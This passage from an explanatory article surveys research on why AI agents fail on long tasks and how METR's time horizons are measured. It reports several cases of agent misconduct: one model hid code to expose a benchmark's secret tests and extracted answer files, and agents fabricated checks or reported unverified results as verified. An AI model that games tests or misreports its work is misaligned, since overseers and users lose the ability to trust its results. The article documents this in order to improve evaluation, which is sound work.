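| Steps are equally hard | 98 steps never fail and two fail half the time | 25% |
| Errors are independent | Half the tasks have no errors, and the rest have a 2% error rate | 57% |
| Errors are never repaired | The agent repairs 80% of them | 82% |
| Every step is necessary | Only 50 of the steps affect the result | 61% |

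Differences in difficulty can make the success rate lower or higher than the average step accuracy suggests. If every month contains the same two hard steps, success is lower. If the errors fall mostly in difficult months, more of the other months are error-free, and success is higher. The average alone doesn't show which case applies.

An error can make further errors more likely. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software agents got 40.4% of steps wrong immediately after a wrong step, but only 3.0% after a right one. These later errors lower the success rate only when the agent could still have completed the task after the first error. An evaluator who averages over all steps would also count them in the error rate e, and so underestimate the chance of a run with no errors.

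The simple model p^n assumes that an agent must get all n steps right to finish a task. This is too pessimistic if the agent can correct its mistakes, unless it also spoils too many correct steps. It is also too pessimistic when some steps are unnecessary, because the agent can get one of those wrong and still finish.

The number of steps in a task is uncertain. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. An evaluator who counts the steps in the record of such a run would overestimate the task's length by a factor of four.

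## What turns an early mistake into a failed task?

In the p^n model, a single error ends the task. A real agent carries on after an error. Later steps may then start from a wrong figure, even if each step is correct in itself. The error can also make new mistakes more likely. A grader that checks only the final result can't distinguish these effects.

### Planting errors in a model's history

Sinha and colleagues designed their running-total task to test whether mistakes lead to more mistakes. In most tasks, an agent may fail because it chose a bad plan, lacked a fact or made an error while carrying out the plan. For this task, the researchers supplied both the plan (the word to look up on each turn) and the knowledge (the dictionary of numbers), so the model only had to carry out the steps.

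A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. For example, if the true total was 40 but the model had written 50, and the next word was worth 7, an answer of 57 counted as correct. Carrying an old mistake forward therefore couldn't lower the score of later turns, yet accuracy still fell as runs went on.

Accuracy might fall over many turns because the text gets longer or because it contains the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. If every earlier answer is right, any decline since turn 1 must come from length. If accuracy drops further as the share of wrong answers rises, the errors caused the further drop.

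Both explanations were right. Accuracy on turn 100 was lower than on turn 1 even with a perfect history, and it fell steadily as the researchers planted more errors. They call the effect of the errors self-conditioning. They suggest this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation.

Software agents, as the previous section noted, make far more errors right after a wrong step than after a right one, and Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, also find that agents' errors cluster in time. But a difficult stretch of work could produce such clustering without one mistake causing the next. Difficulty can't explain the result of the running-total experiment, because the researchers chose which answers were wrong. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026), which discusses what long tests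 add to short ones, describes such interventions as more direct evidence of a mechanism, but also notes that a synthetic task can't settle how agents fail in real work.

Increasing model size solved only part of the problem. Larger models were more accurate on turn 100 when the history contained no errors, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect. But the same models became less accurate as the share of planted errors in the history rose.

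The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models tested used their built-in reasoning before answering. They were equally accurate on turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards these models for right answers rather than likely continuations. They may also have worked on each turn afresh, since their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

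Simpler remedies did less well. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not eliminate self-conditioning. Asking models to recheck the total on every turn helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made new arithmetic errors in the process. Showing a model only its most recent turns did help, because the latest running total contains everything the model needs. The importer's agent can't use this remedy in the same way, because it still needs the supplier list it made at the start of the month.

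Many leading models now reason before answering, so self-conditioning in this pure form may matter less than it did. Sinha and colleagues also looked for it in existing notes on failed agent runs, and estimated that something similar occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. These figures are rough because the researchers searched for notes that described repeated mistakes, and an agent can also repeat a mistake because nothing told it that the first attempt had failed.

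### A wrong count that persists

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) examined how an error persists in a model's work. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, worked through a simple ledger of 400 records, each with a code, two numbers and a random string. For each record, the model had to write how many it had processed so far, copy the code in capitals, add the two numbers and copy the string. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead.

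Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps. Serval then altered one of the model's earlier answers, at about step 100, by adding 10 to the count. Sixteen to twenty steps later, the model was still counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. By Sinha and colleagues' measure, all those later counts would be correct because the model added 1 each time.

Reminding the model of the true count before every message brought all 20 runs back on track within two steps. In a harder version, Serval inserted irrelevant text before each message, which made the model lose count in 15 of 20 runs within 200 steps. With a single reminder after the first error, the count stayed right to the end in only 4 of 15 runs. Five runs never recovered, and the others relapsed or ended too soon to judge. With a reminder before every message, no run lost count.

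The study also shows how grading can hide errors. Serval's original scoring gave each line a single label, so a wrong count concealed any other error on the same line. After scoring each part separately, Serval found that irrelevant text badly disrupted the count but had no clear effect on the sums.

These results come from one small model and a trivial counter, and the reminders came from a program that had the right answer. A harness could easily supply the number of invoices processed, but not the true sender of an ambiguous bill.

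### How the damage spreads

Errors in real tasks spread most directly when an agent reuses a false result as a fact. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long data analyses, defines a cascade error as a turn that is correct in itself but relies on an earlier wrong result. Errors specific to long tasks ranged from 52% of failures for GPT-5.4 to 69% for Kimi-K2.6, and cascades were the largest group of these errors. The benchmark classifies each incorrect turn, so one early mistake that spoils ten later turns adds ten cascades to the count.

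A false result can also outlast the session that produced it. *SEAR* (2026) describes robot-control agents that save lessons for later use. In one run, an agent using Anthropic's Opus wrote a program to check whether the robot had placed an object correctly, and calibrated it on sixteen attempts. The object hadn't moved at all in the only three that failed, so the program had no examples of an object that moved to the wrong place. It later declared success in 699 attempts and was wrong in 91% of them. The agent had saved the result as a fact, and every later session relied on it. The run scored 4.6%, while two other runs with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%. Some of that gap may be luck, since identical setups often gave very different scores.

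Agents can also lose an instruction. A long run may produce more text than a model can read at once, so harnesses often replace older messages with a summary. Suppose the importer tells the agent on the first day never to pay a new supplier without approval. After 120 invoices, the harness condenses the record into a list of finished and unpaid bills. The summary is accurate but omits the rule, so a first payment to Harlow Supplies looks routine. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which such summaries silently dropped a session's constraints.

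Agents can miss details even without a summary. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game for agents, some agents read the instructions early and later overlooked the finer points. They seemed to keep track of long repetitive jobs when a counter showed their progress, but tended to skip small final steps that had no counter.

Other runs fail because the agent keeps doing something that doesn't work. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restarting the agent from an earlier point would not have changed the account's name back.

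Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson introduced in 2025, shows how long such a breakdown can last. An agent runs a simulated vending-machine business in which each decision is simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens. Some runs ended well, but every model tested had runs that derailed after it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or fell into a loop. The breakdowns had no clear link to when the model's context window filled up, so a lack of room for old messages is unlikely to be the main cause. The original results come from models of early 2025 and are a poor guide to how often current agents break down.

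Finally, an agent may declare the work finished too soon. Pakhomov and colleagues used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up values with tools. In 1,350 runs, agents reported that they were done 1,074 times. In 393 of those cases (37%), the grid contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as set. The confirmation meant only that the tool had stored the value, not that the value was correct.

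### Where long runs break

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark for studying how failures change as tasks get longer. It defines length as the smallest number of actions a perfect agent would need, so an agent's own retries don't add to a task's length. Buying a pair of headphones for under $200, for example, takes eight actions. The researchers lengthened tasks in controlled stages by inserting necessary steps or combining several tasks into one.

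Researchers collected more than 3,100 trajectories on over 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. The main comparison used GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. As tasks got longer, success generally held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few added subtasks on website tasks, and later on operating system and database tasks. Success on robot tasks fell steeply almost from the start. Newer models may handle longer tasks, but quoting one maximum length for all tasks would be misleading because the domains differed so much.

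HORIZON sorts failures into seven categories, and a single run can belong to several:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | A web page hasn't finished loading, and the agent acts on the wrong profile |
| Instruction | The agent puts a block in a matching bowl when the instruction said "mismatching" |
| False assumption | The agent assumes that every database table has a column called "created_at" |
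| Planning | The agent deletes a backup before it has finished moving the data |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent proposes a change to payment tables that it had orders never to touch |
| History error accumulation | A table wrongly includes deleted records, and every later analysis reuses it |
| Memory limitation | Notices about who owns which files drop out of the context window |

Catastrophic forgetting here means that the agent ignores an instruction still in its context window, so a bigger window would help with memory limitation but not necessarily with forgetting.

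Wang, Bai and colleagues attribute 72.5% of failures to the course of the run (environment, instruction, planning and accumulated errors) and the other 27.5% to the agent's design (memory, forgetting and false assumptions). They also conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer, but their main breakdown is by domain rather than length, so it supports that conclusion only indirectly.

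An LLM judge assigned the categories. In a check on 40 failed runs, the judge agreed with one expert at 0.84, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.61. Because experts often categorized the same runs differently, the percentages are less certain than they would seem from the 0.84 alone.

### Evidence that agents don't use

HORIZON classifies failures but doesn't measure how long an error goes unnoticed. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied this in 95 failed runs, nearly all by teams of agents answering research questions. Claude read each run in full and recorded where the error entered, what carried it forward and whether anything contradicted it.

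The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 42% of runs, the fault was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 26%, it was a fabrication, such as reporting a check the agent never made.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. When agents responded to a problem, they typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind the problem, and no response fully removed an error.

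These figures cover only failed runs, so they exclude any run in which an agent noticed a contradiction, fixed the error and completed the task. The study describes how failures unfold, but it can't show how often agents in general ignore evidence. A single language model assigned the labels, and no person has repeated the labeling.

Some safeguards might have helped in these runs. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of runs, a fixed statement of the task and its limits in 67%, and checking beliefs against the environment in 43%. Restoring the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would probably have repeated it. These are judgements from reading the same records, and nobody has rerun the agents with the safeguards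 in place.

### How often do agents recover?

*ReflectPO* reports that Qwen3-8B repaired 18.74% of its wrong steps, averaged over two benchmarks. The repair rate per step was similar on both, at 19.2% on a test of software function calls and 17.5% on simulated customer service. But the model fixed every error in 18% of the function-call runs that contained any, and in only 3.4% of such customer-service runs. In customer service, 29% of steps were wrong, compared with 16% for function calls, so a typical run probably had more errors to fix.

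Qwen3-8B is a small model, and these rates don't describe frontier systems. Pakhomov and colleagues had two more recent models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each take over 319 unfinished AgentCE-Bench runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value. The models got 50% of the next few entries right. Those entries usually included the one the agent had gotten wrong, so the figure covers both repairing the error and continuing the work, and isn't directly comparable to *ReflectPO*'s repair rate.

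The researchers also tested what a harness should show the model about the error. A note that named the mistake and gave the correct value raised the share of correct entries to 66%, compared with 51% for a note of the same length with no useful information. They then rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, while the grid still held the wrong one. This lowered the share to 44%, below the result with no change.

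That is consistent with the finding by Sinha and colleagues that models did better when their history contained no errors. In the running-total task, correcting the history corrects everything that matters. But an agent's mistakes also change databases and bank accounts, and deleting a mistake from the record removes a clue that something needs fixing. If a harness changed the log to show a payment to Harlow Supply, the money would still go to Harlow Supplies.

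A second experiment, on tasks in everyday apps, supports this reading. When a database change had not taken place, models told that it had succeeded completed 28% of tasks, compared with 45% for models told that it had failed. When the change had taken place, the success message raised the completion rate from 38% to 49%. The first experiment, however, gave each model only 24 steps to finish. Models with the falsified history used all their steps in 80% of runs, compared with 60% for those with the helpful note, so part of the difference in results may come from the step limit.

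Agents do better when they get a clear signal that they have made a mistake. In *ASIWorld*, whose tests included Claude Opus 5.5, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, though often after much trial and error. They had more trouble with long preparations and small details, where no error message appeared. Subtle errors rarely produce a message, so recovery from a crashed program is weak evidence that an agent would notice a wrong exchange rate.

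Song and Cai measured this difference between acting correctly and understanding the situation. At each step they gave 1 point for a valid action, then subtracted a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the agent's apparent picture of the task matched the true state. On GAIA, the largest gap was 0.857, when agents drew intermediate conclusions, so nearly every action there was valid while the agent's picture of the task was mostly wrong. In ALFWorld's household tasks, agents could correct false beliefs fairly easily, probably because they could go back and look at a room again.

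### Which step was decisive?

Developers who want to fix an agent need to know which step caused the failure, but even the definition is disputable. Let V(t) be the chance that the agent would succeed if it continued from its situation after step t. The damage done at step t is then

V(t − 1) − V(t).

In the supplier run, V might be 90% after step 2. The wrong identification at step 3 might lower it only to 60%, because the agent could still notice the mix-up. V might then fall slowly to 50% over the next few steps and drop to 5% when the transfer goes through. The error began at step 3, but the transfer lowered V the most, so a developer could reasonably work on either.

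Measuring V would mean restarting the agent many times from the same point, since it may act differently each time. Estimating V at one point to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, can take 96 attempts. The run with the renamed account contained 98 actions, so doing this for every action could take about 9,400 attempts. In practice, people and language models read the trajectory and judge what would have happened.

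Who&When is a public collection of 184 failed runs in which people labeled the responsible agent and the decisive step, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues compared the step labels with their own records of where the fault began in 88 of the runs. The two matched exactly in 45% of these runs and were within one step of each other in 59%. In the longer runs, only 45% were within one step.

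Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. In 37 runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues placed the origin earlier than the decisive step, usually because the labelled step acted on a wrong assumption already in a plan. In 11 runs they placed it later, mostly because the agents had repaired the labelled mistake and failed for another reason. In 34 of the 95 failures, a second, independent fault also contributed, so correcting a single step might not have been enough.

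Automatic attribution is therefore hard to score as well as to perform. In the step-grading tests described earlier, even the best LLM judge was wrong about the first error in roughly a third of trajectories. The decisive step is less clearly defined than the first error, because finding it also requires the judge to guess which errors the agent would have recovered from.

The labels can also attribute a failure to an agent when the fault was in the software around it. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched all of Who&When for crashes in which the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the agent in charge of the team. They found them in 26 of the 58 runs by one system. In 25 of those runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written, and in 21 of the 25, the label named an agent other than the one whose request had failed.

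## How long a task can an agent finish, and how is that measured?

Finding the step that ruined an agent's run is often hard, but judging whether the run succeeded is usually easier. For each task, METR's time horizon uses only whether the agent succeeded and how long a skilled person needs to do the task. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes.

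Unlike a count of steps, human time doesn't grow when an agent keeps retrying.

### From a set of tasks to a horizon

METR first collects self-contained tasks, each with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. Time Horizon 1.1, the version it released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours.

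METR then pays professionals to do the tasks under the same conditions as the agents and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of one times four), not the two and a half hours an ordinary average would give. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) estimates that ordinary averages would lengthen its tasks by about 25%. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR has no valid human times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and uses an expert's estimate instead.

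Next, each agent attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt either passes or fails. Language models and keyword searches flag attempts that may have passed by cheating, and people review those.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% towards 0% as tasks get longer. If t is a task's human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply the curve falls, the predicted chance of success is

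p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, this is one half for any value of β. To find the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8 and solve for t:

t = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR chooses the h and β that make the agent's actual passes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks. The curve depends on the logarithm of time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten hours to twenty.

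In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The note also implies an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth as long, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. With that slope, the curve falls slowly, from a predicted success rate of 98% on one-minute tasks to 66% on four-hour tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks. The slope also bears on whether the risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on.

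### The figures so far

METR (2026), in its announcement of Time Horizon 1.1, re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. These are five of them:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
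| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made the curves too shallow, which inflated recent models' horizons. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%, so the last rows of the table are somewhat too high. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 already includes the correction.

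METR estimated in January that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. At the first rate, the horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year, and at the second, about 17-fold. The estimated rate depends partly on the choice of tasks. With the previous task suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

The growth rate is still more reliable than any single horizon. If METR had overestimated the length of every task by 50%, every horizon would be 50% too long, but the ratios between horizons would be correct, and so would the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by adding the uncertainty in the human times to METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more, rising by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted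 for people's failed attempts.

An error that affects only the long tasks would change the measured growth rate. METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. If those estimates are systematically too high, some of the recent acceleration is an artefact. The error would run the other way if METR gave its harder tasks to better engineers, because their times would understate how long those tasks take an ordinary professional. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

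METR published a further update on November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

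### Where the 1.1 suite gives out

Time Horizon 1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours. Once an agent passes most of the tasks, there is little evidence of the task length at which its success rate drops below half, so the estimated horizon depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned the same day that the suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

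The original suite had a similar weakness on shorter tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models' horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, and the suite had only 14 tasks in that range. A developer that happened to train on similar problems could therefore have gained a large lead on the chart.

Results on a handful of tasks can still move a horizon by hours. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference came from a few research-engineering problems in RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of them, which Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly reflects the noise in a small set of tasks.

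Failures on easy tasks, which would most worry someone relying on an agent, can lengthen its 50% horizon, the headline figure. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR changed all of those failures to successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because a logistic curve can fit failures on very easy tasks only by sloping more gently, and a gentler slope reaches 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon rose as expected, almost doubling to more than two hours.

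METR also tried other reasonable curves, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. The new 50% figures mostly stayed inside the published intervals, but only because the intervals are so wide.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose lengths METR has overestimated. A rough correction would lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

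### When the agent cheats

METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. For example, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests, and on another task it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly twice and cheats its way to a pass four times. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same choice had an enormous effect:

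| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of the three figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data on several of the long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. OpenAI had to approve publication of METR's findings, though METR says the approval requirement did not change its conclusions.

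How to score cheating depends on what the time horizon is used for. An importer who needs a correct ledger gains nothing from an agent that tricks the checker, so cheating should count as failure. But that rule might mislead an evaluator who wants to know whether a model is capable of dangerous work, since an agent that cheated on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating can also mislead, because if an agent cheats mainly on the tasks it finds hardest, the remaining attempts make it look more capable than it is.

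### Is every doubling the same size?

A time horizon expresses an AI system's ability in units of human time, which only works well if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, checked this using METR's results for 26 AI systems. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In their version, a system of ability α passes a task of difficulty θ with probability

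1 / (1 + e^(−(α − βθ))).

METR in effect assumes that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty follow a flexible curve that could flatten or steepen but never fall. They found that it rose fairly steadily over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI system, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is therefore only slightly harder, on average, than one that takes 3 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 requires much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

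Nguyen and Fithian tested their method on task families they had left out of the fitting. It predicted successes and failures better than a version of METR's method on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the two methods produce nearly the same curves. The new method therefore changes the estimated horizons of earlier systems more than those of recent ones, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

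It also weakens forecasts. The suite ends at 30 hours, and another flat stretch beyond that point could let horizons jump from a week to several months with little real progress. A steep stretch would have the opposite effect.

Their estimates of ability alone, which involve no conversion into human time, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly after rescaling. METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where its units are misleading.

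### What does 80% mean?

A separate problem with the 80% horizon is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task of average difficulty. If it has a 97% chance on the easier half of one-hour tasks and a 35% chance on the harder half, it would succeed on only 66% of them overall. Tasks drawn at random would have to be shorter than an hour for the agent to succeed on 80% of them.

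A user who cannot tell in advance which tasks are hard needs the second figure, which averages over differences in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian calculate their horizons this way. They also cite a February 2026 critique by the statistician Jonas Moss, which claims in its title that METR's 80% horizons are "an order of magnitude off". METR's own checks suggest that the errors are smaller and mostly make the 80% horizons too short. METR describes the 80% figure as something of an afterthought. It comes from the same two numbers, h and β, as the 50% horizon, so better results on very hard tasks can lower the 80% figure.

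METR does not publish a 99% horizon. The fitted curve for Opus 4.6 would put it at about 20 seconds, but that figure reflects the assumed shape of the curve far more than evidence about reliability. METR estimates that a proper measurement would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, which agrees with the 3/n rule. The answer keys would also have to be nearly perfect. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a flawless agent would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

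### What a horizon tells an employer

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work unattended for 12 hours. With a 50% success rate on tasks of that length, an agent may always pass some and always fail others, rather than having an even chance on each.

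The people METR timed were also new to each problem. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires or freelancers, who lack an experienced employee's background. An employee who knows the firm's software could do many of the "12-hour" tasks much faster, so the agent would replace fewer hours of that employee's work than its horizon suggests.

Horizons vary greatly between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but those for computer use that depends on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' visual perception was poor. With a 40-fold difference, a 12-hour horizon in software would correspond to 18 minutes of visual computer use. The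 models tested are now old, so the ratio may have changed.

An employer also needs more than a 50% chance of success. METR notes that some work is worth automating only if an agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly where mistakes are costly and hard to detect. If the horizon doubles, the agent may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix, so the supervision it needs won't fall by half.

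Bookkeeping would also raise the question of what counts as one task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. By that rule, the importer's month of bookkeeping is mostly a short task done 200 times, although it takes about 1,000 actions. The invoices are not fully separate, since they share a list of suppliers, and one wrong entry can affect many of them. An agent with a horizon of many hours could still easily make a mistake somewhere among the 200, and its horizon is a poor measure of how likely that is.

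### Tests made from real assignments

Real assignments avoid some of these problems because professionals, rather than test designers, decide what the work involves. The Remote Labor Index, described earlier, uses freelance projects. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, collected assignments from working professionals to test predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs by 2026 or 2027. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that leading systems completed about one assignment in four.

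That result seems hard to reconcile with horizons of 12 hours or more. On the fitted curve for Opus 4.6, a success rate of one in four corresponds to tasks that take a person about 75 hours. Unless the Berkeley assignments were that long, agents did much worse on them than on METR's tasks of the same length. This would fit METR's findings that horizons differ widely between fields and that agents do worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with unclear requirements. However, a completion rate can't be read as a horizon because it depends on the mix of assignments. Adding easy ones would raise it without any change in the agents.

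Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that automatically scored tests favour clear-cut tasks and therefore overstate the length of task that agents can finish in real research. METR partly agrees. It notes that developers can train models on any task a program can grade, so such tasks predict real performance only if they are more realistic than the ones developers train on.

### Full and partial credit

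A success rate also depends on how the test scores nearly correct work. METR gives full credit or none, so an agent that completes nine tenths of a task scores the same as one that never starts. Other tests give credit for each correct part.

Suppose a ledger has 200 entries and an agent gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others. With partial credit, its average score is q. With full credit for a perfect ledger only, it is q^200:

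| Entries right | Partial credit | Full credit |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 50% | practically 0% |
| 90% | 90% | practically 0% |
| 99.5% | 99.5% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 82% |

An improvement from 50% to 90% looks large under partial credit but doesn't register under full credit, because full-credit scores stay near zero until the individual parts become very reliable. Full credit can therefore make steady progress look like a sudden breakthrough. An improvement from 99.5% to 99.9% looks trivial under partial credit, but it more than doubles the number of perfect months, which full credit shows.

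To give partial credit, the designer must decide how much each part of the task is worth. If every entry counts equally, paying the wrong company lowers an agent's score no more than misdating a stationery bill. An agent may also earn most of the marks for routine early steps, such as opening files and listing invoices, without producing anything the importer could use. Giving credit only for complete success avoids these decisions, but the designer must still set the threshold for success. That is easy when a program either runs or crashes, and harder when the task is to make it as fast as possible. Evaluators lose little by reporting both scores, along with the worst error in each attempt.

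### Building longer tests

Tests for today's agents need longer tasks, which are expensive to calibrate. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. At the $150 an hour it has assumed for expert work, four attempts at a 40-hour task would cost $24,000, and thirty such tasks would cost $720,000, even if everybody succeeded.

The easiest alternative is to chain short tasks together. If an agent completes each of ten one-hour tasks 90% of the time, and the tasks don't affect each other, it completes all ten about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Testing the whole chain adds information only if the result differs from 35%. If the agent completed only 20% of the chains, something about the longer run, such as the agent's earlier mistakes or a crowded context window, would be hurting its performance.

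A chain of tasks resembles a long project only if later tasks depend on earlier ones. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who remembers the previous attempts. Ready-made tasks that are chained together rarely depend on each other this way. They test whether an agent can keep going, but not whether it can plan a large piece of work or recognize, weeks in, that the original plan was wrong.

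Checkpoints divide a genuinely long task into stages. Suppose a 40-hour project has four stages, and an agent completes the first 80% of the time. Starting each later stage from a correct version of the work so far, it completes them 50%, 40% and 50% of the time. Its estimated chance of completing the project is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 8%.

An evaluator who ran the full project 25 times would expect only two successes and would learn little about where the other runs went wrong. With 25 attempts at each stage, the evaluator can see that the third stage is the hardest and can compare agents that almost never finish the whole project.

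The 8% is probably too high. In a real run, the agent would start the third stage with its own output from the second, including errors that the checkpoint's grader had missed. Starting from a corrected state removes the compounding failures that a long test should reveal. It also commits every agent to the designer's route, although an agent with a better plan might never pass through the second checkpoint. Checking the estimate requires some uninterrupted runs. If agents finish far fewer than 8% of them, the gap roughly measures the damage that inherited errors do.

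Open-ended projects graded by experts come closest to real work, because the agent may have to choose what to do as well as do it. METR's November update includes such tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America quotes Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the test of AI-written research papers described earlier, as welcoming the change and saying the models' difficulties did not surprise him.

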